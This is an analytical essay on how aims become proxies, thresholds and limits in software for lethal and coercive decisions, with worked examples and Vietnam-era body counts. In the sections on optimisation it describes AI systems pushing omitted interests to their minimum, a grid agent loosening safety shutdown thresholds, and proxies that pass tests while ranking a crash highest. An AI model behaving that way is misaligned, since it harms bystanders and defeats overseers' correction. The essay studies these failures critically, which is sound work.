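# Objectives, constraints and proxies in AI systems for lethal and coercive decisions

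## How an aim becomes a score, a threshold and a limit

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Online shops and navigation apps use it. Armed forces also use it to help pick targets, courts to help decide who waits for trial in jail, and police, immigration and welfare agencies to help decide whom to detain or investigate. Arthur Holland Michel, in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), groups shopping and targeting tools together because both either present relevant information or propose ways to reach a goal. The ICRC, or International Committee of the Red Cross, works to protect people in armed conflict and promotes the law of war.

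Before such software can rank anything, someone has to specify what counts as a good answer. The specification consists of an aim, a target variable, an objective, a threshold, one or more constraints and some form of human review, and people usually decide on them in about that order.

### From fire deaths to a list of addresses

An invented city wants fewer people to die in house fires. Its fire chief believes overcrowded rented homes are the most dangerous. The city has 50,000 rented homes and enough inspectors for 1,000 visits a year. An inspector can get a warrant, fine the landlord and order everybody out the same day.

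The aim is fewer deaths, but the city has perhaps three fire deaths a year, too few for a model to find a pattern in. So the city needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim, much as arrest often stands in for crime. It has ten years of inspection reports, and it picks "an inspector recorded overcrowding here" as the target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train a predictive model to predict.

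*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on fairness in machine learning, calls this step problem formulation, the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. Its example is a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and instead predicts the probability that someone will miss a payment. Passi and Barocas, in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), point out that an organisation can choose a target that suits its purposes but burdens one group, when another target would have served at least as well with less unequal effects. They add that records may be less accurate for some groups than for others. In the city, inspectors mostly went where neighbours complained, so the reports partly reflect who has neighbours that complain. Fire-brigade call-outs might have served the city better than these inspections. The city could also easily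 check whether the homes with recorded overcrowding had more fires. If they did not, recorded overcrowding is a poor proxy, however accurately the model predicts it.

Military proxies are harder to check. Nobody can measure hostile intent, as Holland Michel notes, so a system has to infer it from what sensors can detect. A system can count the calls between two phones, but it can only assume that the calls reveal membership of the same armed group and that each phone has one user. A war correspondent may visit the same places and talk to the same people as a fighter does.

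Once the city has a target variable, it needs an objective, which is the quantity that a system, or the organisation using it, tries to make as large or as small as possible. The housing department chooses "violations found". If pᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that an inspector would record overcrowding at home i, the task is to choose the set V of at most 1,000 homes with the largest possible sum of pᵢ. That sum is the number of violations the department can expect to find. It has no term for a family made homeless by an order to vacate. A formal result describes how hard optimisation can affect interests that the objective leaves out.

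Military planning software can include a target's importance or an asset's vulnerability in its objective only after a person or a model has given it a value. Holland Michel warns that the measures of "success" in some of these tools are not firmly tied to what success and lawful conduct would mean in practice. Even if the software works perfectly, a planner might set it to favour speed above everything else when the presence of civilians calls for minimising the risk to them.

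The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person or place for action. In this city the budget determines the threshold. The city can make 1,000 visits, so the cut-off is the score of the thousandth home on the list. If the city hires ten more inspectors, the cut-off drops, and they visit families whom the city would have left alone last year, although nothing about those families' homes has changed.

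A constraint is a limit that an acceptable option must satisfy however well it scores on the objective. The city adopts two: no visits at night, and no more than a quarter of all visits in any one district. A constraint rules out every plan that breaks it but doesn't rank the plans that satisfy it. A plan that sends 24% of visits to one district passes just as a plan that sends 5% does, and the constraint doesn't steer the optimiser towards the lower figure. The alternative is a penalty, an amount that the developer subtracts from the objective for each extra visit to the same district. A penalty also counts against plans that would pass the limit, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Neither has any effect if the people writing the specification forget to include it. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, worried on the ICRC's blog in 2024 about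 a targeting system that prioritises eliminating enemy combatants over any limit on harm to civilians.

Last, an officer reads each file and signs it. Whether this is a safeguard depends on how many files she has that morning, whether she sees anything besides the score, and what happens to her if she says no. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In its own observations on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC says the risk grows when the output fits what the user already expected. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge an output, to compare it with another source, and to have time to think.

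Militaries hope to save time with planning tools. Holland Michel cites an experiment in which one tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. Some of the time saved was presumably drudgery, but the ICRC notes that deliberately slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. A reviewer who gets a finished plan in 20 minutes will be under pressure to approve it just as quickly.

### Who chooses and who is chosen

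The operator, here the officer, uses the system's output. The commissioning body, here the city, orders and pays for the system and owns the aim. The developer builds the system. A third party is anyone affected by a decision who doesn't use, commission or build the system. Third parties include the person scored, here the tenant, and bystanders, who have no score of their own, such as the tenant's children or the couple downstairs who lose their flat when the city closes the building.

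Often, nobody on the first side takes responsibility for the target variable. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which describes a simulator for comparing target variables, reports that developers may take the target as given and concentrate on data quality and accuracy, while non-technical managers either do not understand the effects of the choice or do not know that anybody made one. In the city, the department thinks it bought a fire-safety model, and the developer thinks it delivered a good predictor of inspection reports. Both are right, but nobody has asked whether a model that predicts inspection reports well is also a good fire-safety model.

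A decision is lethal when carrying it out means using force that is likely to kill. It is coercive when an authority can impose it on a person who refuses, by detention, forced entry, seizure or compulsory investigation. People subject to these decisions cannot opt out the way users of shopping and navigation software can. A driver who distrusts a suggested route can ignore it or delete the app. A tenant whose home a model selects for inspection did not choose the model and may not know it exists. He cannot switch to another housing department, and if he refuses entry, the inspector returns with a warrant. Someone under an air strike usually gets no notice and cannot appeal in time. Bystanders have no file that they could ask an agency to correct, although there are methods for identifying such people before anyone switches a system on.

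The lack of an exit also limits what the commissioning body learns. The city records a mistaken visit as one wasted inspector-hour, and it learns of any harm to the family only if someone asks them.

### A 1% error rate and a 35% error rate

Two measures of error sound alike but can have very different values. The false positive rate is the number of people the system flags who do not meet the definition, divided by the total number who do not meet it. The share wrongly flagged is that same number of people divided by the total number the system flags.

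Suppose that 20,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 meet some definition, such as membership of an armed group. A system with a 1% false positive rate correctly flags 90% of them, or 18,000 people, and misses 2,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000, which is 9,800 people. The list therefore has 27,800 names, of which about 35% are wrong. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the system's false positive rate as 1%.

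The reason is the base rate, the proportion of the population that meets the definition at all. When that proportion is small, even a tiny fraction of everybody else is a lot of people. Keeping the same system and changing only the base rate gives these results:

| People who meet the definition, per 1,000,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
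| 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |

A stricter threshold flags fewer people wrongly but misses more true members. Suppose a higher cut-off lowers the false positive rate to 0.2% but catches only 60% of 20,000 true members. The system now flags 1,960 people wrongly, about 14% of a much shorter list, and misses 8,000 members instead of 2,000. We cannot calculate which outcome is better, because that depends on what happens to the people on the list and what the people missing from it go on to do.

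Both measures also leave out the people who live with someone wrongly flagged. If each of the 9,800 wrongly flagged people lives with three others, that is another 29,400 people. "Correctly flagged" means only that a case meets the definition being used, which in the city would be a match with what an inspector would have written down. A rate measured in testing may not hold in a different setting, since AI systems tend to fail in environments other than those their developers built them for, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

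### Three duties in the law of war

The housing inspector answers to ordinary administrative law, while international humanitarian law applies in armed conflict. The ICRC says humanitarian law covers AI as it does any other means of fighting. Three duties under that law matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precautions require the parties to take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces this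 duty to Articles 57 and 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 58 extends the duty to protecting civilians under a party's own control from the effects of attacks.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that these duties presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack cannot delegate that judgement to a machine process. It therefore rejects translating the duties directly into a specification, with distinction as a classifier, proportionality as a constraint and precautions as a checklist.

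A system may correctly recognise an enemy soldier, but shooting him would still be unlawful if he is too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and both vary from one attack to the next. A fixed ceiling on expected civilian deaths can therefore be a useful limit but cannot be the legal test, because harm below the ceiling may still be excessive when the target matters little. According to Holland Michel, software that is said to have the rules built in contains a mathematical approximation of selected things that someone was able to measure.

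The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that decision-support tools may still help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. Commanders have to consider the information available to them, and software can give them more of it. But in the ICRC's view, a commander who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

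An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. It responds to sensor readings that match a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. It does not have to use AI. The ICRC counts mines, but not decision-support systems, as autonomous weapon systems.

Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), say the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Commanders can restrict an autonomous weapon's target types, area and duration of operation, and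 may keep a way to switch it off. With decision support, safety therefore depends almost entirely on whether the user can question and reject the output. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, but decision support can also draw up the target list beforehand and assess the damage afterwards.

The line between supporting a decision and making it can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A decision-support tool can move gradually towards the second arrangement without any change of mode. Holland Michel observes that if the tool finds the target, picks the weapon and drafts the plan, the operator may only approve or reject a single proposal. An operator who has a few seconds and no other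 source to consult still formally makes the decision but adds little to it in practice.

According to SIPRI, the international debate was mostly about autonomous weapons until 2023. Viveros Álvarez thinks decision support systems could affect far more lives, particularly in cities, because they can propose targets faster than anybody can properly check them. Her claim is a forecast and she gives no count, but arithmetic supports it, because even a low error rate, applied to enough names, puts thousands of people in danger.

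## What optimisation does to interests the objective leaves out

Leaving people out of an objective, as the housing department did with the families it evicts, matters most when the software can raise its score by taking away their time, money or safety.

To see how this happens, suppose an investigations office has 100 staff hours a week to divide among closing cases, verifying that it has the right person, and warning people who live near a planned raid. Let c, v and w be the hours spent on these tasks respectively, and let the true value of the week's work be ln c + ln v + ln w. The logarithms mean that each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before. The best plan is therefore to spend 33⅓ hours on each task. Under any other split, moving a little time from the task with the most hours to the task with the fewest would add more value than it removed.

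Management then sets the scheduling software to maximise cases closed, which depend on c alone. The software assigns all 100 hours to closing cases. After the office raids the wrong flat, somebody adds a constraint of at least 10 hours of verification, and the software assigns 90 hours to closing cases, 10 to verification and none to warnings. The constraint secures only those 10 hours of verification, because any more verification, or any time spent on warnings, would still reduce the number of cases closed.

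| Instruction to the software | Hours (cases, verification, warnings) | True value with logarithms | True value with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise true value | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| Maximise cases closed | 100, 0, 0 | −∞ | 10.0 |
| The same, with at least 10 hours of verification | 90, 10, 0 | −∞ | 12.6 |
| The same, with at least 10 hours of warnings as well | 80, 10, 10 | 9.0 | 15.3 |

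The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so by that measure the verification rule achieves nothing as long as nobody gets a warning. Using the logarithm is an extreme assumption. With square roots instead, the rule recovers part of the loss, but the neighbours still get no warning before the raid.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. Their model has a principal, which is a person or company, and a robot that acts on the principal's behalf. The model describes the world by L numbers called attributes, and the principal's utility U rises with each of them.

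Resources are limited, which the model represents with a constraint function C that rises with every attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The principal names only J of the L attributes and gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on those alone. The robot then keeps raising this proxy utility for as long as the constraint allows.

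If this process settles down, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. While any unnamed attribute is still above its floor, the robot can get a higher score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a named one, so it has not finished optimising.

A floor need not be terrible, and the main theorem concerns when it is. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the principal below that level, provided that an attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that the possible states with at least a given utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one common way to meet this condition. Without it, the guarantee fails because some incomplete proxy can be optimised along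 a path that keeps returning to acceptable utility. The investigations office meets the condition if its attributes are the logarithms of the hours, which can fall without limit while the hours still add up to 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The optimiser eventually does more harm than good, whichever two of the four the designers include in the proxy. When the proxy is revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises and then falls. An agency that ran a three-month trial could easily see only the rise.

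This argument depends mainly on the shared resource. If a warning took no staff time, maximising cases closed would give the software no reason to cut warnings. So before applying the theorem to a real system, one should ask how protecting the omitted interest would hinder the objective. Often it would take time, since checking an identity delays an arrest.

### Two remedies for a principal who can see the damage

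One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Every gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, because the omitted attributes stay the same. This is difficult in practice because it requires holding constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do robustly.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals the principal checks the state of the world and either issues a new proxy or switches the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot can severely reduce an unnamed attribute for a negligible gain, and in that worst case it is best to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices unnamed attributes only to benefit named ones. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility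 it yields per unit of the shared resource. If the principal names the most sensitive attributes, and the robot moves slowly enough for the principal to react, each round increases the principal's utility until the highest sensitivities are equal.

The two remedies together reach the best possible state under somewhat stronger mathematical assumptions. In each round the principal names only the most and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest. Suppose the office starts with 70 hours on cases, 20 on verification and 10 on warnings. A task's sensitivity is one divided by the hours spent on it, so warnings are the most sensitive and cases the least. Verification stays at 20 hours while cases and warnings split the other 80 equally, at 40 each. In the next round warnings stay at 40 while cases and verification split the other 60, at 30 each. Further rounds approach the equal split among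 all three tasks.

### When the omitted interests belong to somebody else

All of this concerns one principal who forgot to include some of what he wants in the objective. He notices when those things disappear, and he can switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the aggregation of several people's preferences to future work, which would be needed to account for people such as the neighbours of a raided flat.

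If management truly doesn't care about warnings, its utility is ln c + ln v, and a system that maximises it perfectly gives warnings no hours. By management's standard, nothing has gone wrong. But if the neighbours' interests also count, even management's complete and accurate utility is an incomplete proxy, and the argument about floors applies to it. Aligning the system more closely with the commissioning body would not fix this.

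Most organisations care somewhat about the interests their objective leaves out. If management gives warnings a tenth of the weight it gives each of the other two tasks, its best split is about 47.6 hours on each of those tasks and 4.8 on warnings. Repeatedly updating the objective moves the split to that point and no further, because management's own sensitivities guide the updates. The updates might not get even that far, since the weekly figures on closed cases don't cover a neighbour who got no warning, and that neighbour cannot issue a new proxy or switch anything off.

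The timing of corrections also matters. In the model, an attribute that has fallen can rise again once the principal adds it to the objective, but a later correction can't help someone who has already been killed.

Freezing unnamed attributes is more promising for third parties, because it protects them whether or not the principal values them. Someone still has to identify these people and measure how they are doing. Freezing also preserves the starting position, so an office that has never given warnings can continue to give none.

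### What a limit says about the price of harm

A hard limit and a penalty that produce the same decision today can produce very different ones next year. Suppose a police unit can make more genuine arrests by accepting more wrongful detentions, and h wrongful detentions a month allow 20√h genuine arrests. A hard limit of 25 wrongful detentions a month then gives 100 genuine arrests.

If the limit rose from 25 wrongful detentions to 26, the unit would make about two more genuine arrests. This rate of exchange is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It comes from maximising 20√h − λ(h − 25), and at the limit it equals 10/√25 = 2. The limit therefore treats one more wrongful detention as not worth two more genuine arrests. A limit of 4 implies a rate of five arrests per detention, and a limit of 100 implies a rate of one. Whoever wrote "no more than 25" may never have thought about such a rate and may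 find the idea repugnant. The multiplier measures how many genuine arrests the unit forgoes when the limit is tightened slightly, not how much a month in a cell harms the person detained.

A penalty sets a weight on each wrongful detention instead of a maximum number. If the software subtracts 2 for each one, it maximises 20√h − 2h and again chooses 25. If better data then doubles the arrests to 40√h, the penalty leads the software to choose 100 wrongful detentions. The hard limit still allows only 25, although allowing one more would now add about 4 arrests rather than 2. If arrests instead fall to half their original level, the penalty cuts wrongful detentions to about 6, while the limit still allows 25. A limit therefore caps the number of wrongful detentions whatever the data, while a penalty fixes how many arrests must be gained to justify each additional one and lets the total vary.

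When harm is below the limit, the constraint's multiplier is zero, so the constraint does nothing to reduce harm further. An organisation that wants less harm wherever it can be avoided with little loss to the objective therefore needs a penalty on harm as well as a limit.

Comparing the trade-offs implied by different limits also reveals avoidable harm. Suppose two identical units have limits of 4 and 100 wrongful detentions. Together they make 240 genuine arrests and 104 wrongful detentions. With a limit of 36 each, they would make the same 240 arrests with only 72 wrongful detentions. The same method can measure the trade-off implied by a fairness constraint in bail decisions.

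### A limit per decision does not cap the total

Many limits apply to one decision at a time, as the reported limits on civilian deaths per target in Gaza did. If each decision may cause at most k expected deaths and there are n decisions, the rule permits up to k × n expected deaths and does not restrict n.

A limit on expected deaths per plan permits more deaths in total as the number of plans grows, and software tends to increase that number. In the planning experiment, a tool cut 16 hours of work to 20 minutes, which would allow 48 plans in the time one took before. With a limit of two expected deaths per plan, the permitted total would rise from 2 to 96 without any change to the rule. The additional plans would probably concern less important targets, since planners usually begin with the most important ones, but the limit would still allow two deaths for each. Planners can also divide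 an operation with six expected deaths into three that each meet the limit.

Under a limit on total harm, each decision uses part of an allowance that other decisions could have used, so the planner has a reason to avoid harm even when a plan is well within the per-decision limit. However, staff may come to treat the allowance as something to use up. A limit on the total also does not determine whether any particular decision is acceptable, so it can only supplement a per-decision limit.

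Both limits apply to estimates. Suppose that every proposed operation would cause three deaths on average, but half the estimates are 1.5 and half are 4.5. Only the operations with the low estimates meet a limit of two. Those operations are approved and cause three deaths each on average, 50% over the limit, even though the estimates for all the proposed operations were right on average.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

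Errors of that kind are part of a wider problem with using measures as targets. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

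Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is the goal plus some error, and picking the highest scores also picks errors that inflate them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with, since a statistician who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can adjust them downward.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation selects cases outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. A model trained on ordinary flats may give its highest scores to hostels registered as flats. The correlation can change abruptly, and the change is hard to predict from cases with moderate scores.

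Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, but selecting for length may produce answers that are longer without being more informative. Safe buildings may also attract few complaints, but making it harder to complain doesn't make buildings safer.

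In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy, as when a landlord hides mattresses before an inspection. People under surveillance have strong reasons to do this, but only those who know about the surveillance can. A targeting system might therefore become worst at finding the careful fighters it was built to find, while ordinary civilians' scores stay the same.

### When a proxy is good enough

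Goodhart's law does not always hold, because a proxy with errors can remain useful under heavy optimisation. Whether it does depends largely on the size of its rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the weak form becomes the strong form as the distribution of errors becomes heavier-tailed, meaning enormous errors become less rare.

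Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. When both G and ξ follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, selecting ever higher values of M keeps raising the expected value of G, even though M eventually becomes almost useless for ranking by G within the selected group. They call this benign. If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are uncorrelated, the expected value of G approaches 80% of the cut-off value of M.

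In their harmful case, the goal has no extreme values and the error has a heavy tail, so a very high score usually means a very large error. They also assume that large errors go with low values of the goal, so the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as optimisation continues. This one constructed example doesn't show that most proxies behave this way.

A database that merges two people's phone records might produce such an error, giving one of them a score higher than any real fighter's. An agency could look for such errors by auditing its highest-scoring cases separately, because a random sample would contain few of them. But a benign result is benign only for the goal in the equation. If G is the number of violations found, neither G nor ξ accounts for what happens to the evicted family.

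### How far the pessimistic results reach

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. One of Neth's objections to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is that they consider only proxies with attributes missing. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) follow up on this point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* by studying proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. The same problem arises in the office if the score gives one point per hour on cases and half a point per hour on each other task. The software still puts all 100 hours into closing cases, even though all three tasks now count.

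Testing doesn't necessarily catch a bad proxy either. In one example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states, and its values match the humans' in three of them. The fourth state is a crash, which the agent ranks highest. They prove a stronger result for a continuous world, where some proxy can pass any test, however strict, and still rank the worst state highest, because it can differ from the humans' values in a region too small for the test to detect. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. They don't estimate how often training would produce one, and they regard the one in their proof as unnatural.

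The most alarming conclusion is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), where Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider an objective that scores only outcomes and that a designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. They argue that a capable enough system will then tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Their lower bound on that information is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must cover. It must cover many because most will prove unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes for one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

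The proof assumes that the system knows its environment and finds the best policy in it. A model that sorts 50,000 addresses once a month is very far from such a system. The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and his co-authors call this a limitation and relax it by grouping similar outcomes, though they argue that the number stays large. Their example of an agent that runs an electricity grid is closer to real software. Its objective counts outages, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns.

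Their earlier paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), describes a failure that requires less capability. An agent moves between an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1 and an end worth a large amount. Suppose that the end is worth 100 and that the agent waits 100 steps on average before it can leave the ordinary state. Repeatedly passing through the means to the end earns about 0.97 per step. If the proxy mistakenly credits the means with 5, staying at the means forever scores 5 per step, while going on to the end scores about 1.03. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

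This happens because the agent can rarely achieve its goal but can repeat a harmful means to it without limit. The theorem covers only this three-state example, a limit acknowledged in the paper, but both features are familiar. The city, for example, can prevent perhaps three fire deaths a year but can order an inspection every day.

### What limiting optimisation achieves

If strong optimisation of a poor proxy is dangerous, one response is to optimise less. Marklund and his co-authors (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their setup, the system maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from baseline behaviour, where λ measures optimisation pressure. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some positive λ do better than the baseline, provided that baseline policies which looked equally good beforehand sometimes turn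 out to differ. The theorem does not give a method for finding that λ.

Even mild optimisation can go wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2025 finding of failures when a system only generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. An agency that scores everybody and acts on the people with the highest scores selects in much the same way.

Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. The city could draw its 1,000 visits at random from the 5,000 highest-scoring homes. It would find fewer violations, but an abnormally high score would no longer guarantee a visit. Because those 5,000 homes are a tenth of the total, no home is more than ten times as likely to get a visit as under a completely random draw. Expected harm is therefore at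 most ten times what random visits would cause, however bad the model's errors are.

That is reassuring only if random visits are fairly harmless. Marklund and his co-authors make a similar assumption when they treat an untrained system as useless but safe, such as a robot that falls over. A police unit that raids random addresses, or an air force that bombs them, is dangerous, so ten times its expected harm is not a useful limit. Staying close to existing practice has the same weakness if that practice already ignores the people next door.

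## Wartime measures of success before AI

Armed forces chose proxies long before they had software to optimise them. In the Second World War and in Vietnam, people gathered the figures and acted on them, so the results cannot be blamed on a model.

### Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships

Early in the Second World War, enemy aircraft badly damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the British fitted some ships with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive and were needed elsewhere, and the crews had little training. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth installing. Morse and Kimball tell the story in *Methods of Operations Research*, an early textbook on using quantitative methods to inform decisions.

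The first measure was the share of attacks in which the gunners shot down the aircraft. It was about 4%, which made the guns look like a waste. But the guns were meant to protect ships, and a pilot under fire may aim badly even if nobody hits him. The analysts therefore compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or didn't use it. According to *OR in the Atlantic*, an article on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, firing cut the chance of being sunk in a level bombing attack from 25% to 10%, and the results for dive-bombing were similar.

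At those rates, in 100 attacks the guns would bring down about 4 aircraft and save about 15 ships. Morse and Kimball thought the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by a factor of more than 2, and these guns cut it by a factor of 2.5.

Although the second comparison was not an experiment, it at least addressed the right question. The attack had probably surprised the crews of some of the ships that never fired, and a surprised ship may be easier to hit whether or not it has a gun, so alertness may explain part of the difference.

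The same approach could count against protective equipment. Some merchant ships hung nets from booms to stop torpedoes. In theory, the nets stopped about 59% of the torpedoes that hit them and covered three quarters of the ship, which gives 44% protection. About 600 ships had nets before there was enough experience to check this figure. Submarines had torpedoed 25 of these ships, only 10 of which were known to have had their nets out. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of 3½ ships and their cargoes, at an initial cost of about twice that, and recommended fitting no more. As Morse and Kimball describe it, the review covered money, time, cargo space and the labour needed to build and maintain the nets, but not the lives of seamen, some of which the nets presumably saved.

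### The body count in Vietnam

In a guerrilla war, an army can seldom show progress by capturing important cities. For this reason, Moïse thinks in *The War in Numbers* that heavy American reliance on statistics in Vietnam was perhaps inevitable. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had made his name with statistical analysis for the Army Air Forces and loved briefings full of figures. But Moïse doubts that the military would have been much less interested in statistics without him.

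The American headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), never got permission for large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. It put much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. To judge whether this was working, MACV needed figures for enemy losses. Its main source was the body count, the number of enemy dead that soldiers reported finding on the battlefield.

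Other measures were easier to collect but could still misdirect people. In 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. A South Vietnamese naval officer recalled that the patrols then concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, instead of areas where they were more likely to find guerrillas. More fishermen had to submit to searches, but this did not make the coast safer.

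Moïse says that MACV pressed unit commanders for high body counts and that an officer who reported low ones damaged his chances of promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, adds that field commanders generally served for only six or twelve months. Rebuilding a district or winning support for its government takes much longer. The body count was the only result a commander could reliably raise before his next evaluation, so he had a reason to seek out fights. Askonas cites Goodhart's law because the people who reported the count were also judged by it.

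Some officers made up numbers, and others counted civilians killed in the crossfire as enemy troops. Robert Gard, a retired general whom Askonas quotes, said that when body count is the measure of success, "there's a tendency to count every body as an enemy soldier."

Counting dead civilians as enemy dead is worse than leaving civilians out of the objective. Suppose one unit waits for villagers to leave and then kills 10 fighters. A second unit attacks immediately with helicopters, kills 10 fighters and 15 villagers, and reports 25 enemy dead. A measure that ignored civilians would score the two units equally, but the body count makes the second unit look two and a half times as successful because it killed the villagers.

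The best-known case is Operation Speedy Express, under Major General Julian Ewell. According to Askonas, Ewell's division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 bodies. That ratio is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the dead were civilians, since survivors may have carried weapons away. *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, recounts that two *Newsweek* reporters investigated in 1971 and that a US official told them as many as 5,000 non-combatants had died. If that many did die, and the division reported all of them as enemy, civilians made up nearly half of its count.

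American advisers had already complained in 1969 that the division was raising its body count by killing civilians. General Creighton Abrams, then the head of MACV, learned of their reports. He also gave Ewell a higher command.

### What officers said about the count

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had run operations analysis at the US command in Vietnam (MACV), sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had commanded there. Jones (2026), writing for the US Army War College, reports that 64% of them, about 111, completed it. Of these, 61% said the body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio (enemy deaths relative to one's own side's) a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the scale of the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army."

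The generals who didn't reply to Kinnard's survey might have judged the body count less harshly. But those who did reply had good reason to defend it, since it had measured their own success. Kinnard had promised them anonymity, so they could answer candidly.

H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, described how the false figures arose. After a battle, people would radio him for a body count. If he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them. MACV then added an estimate of the enemy soldiers who had died of wounds elsewhere or been permanently disabled. By 1967 this was 35 for every 100 bodies, so an invented count of 250 became about 338 enemy losses.

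The total may still have been roughly right. Askonas thinks it was off by no more than 15 or 20%. Moïse also doubts that MACV seriously exaggerated total enemy losses, because so many enemy soldiers died from shelling, bombing or disease where no American could count them. In his view, these deaths at least balanced the false reports. Askonas says that assessments of artillery and air strikes were fairly careful, but Moïse says it was seldom practical to inspect the places they had hit.

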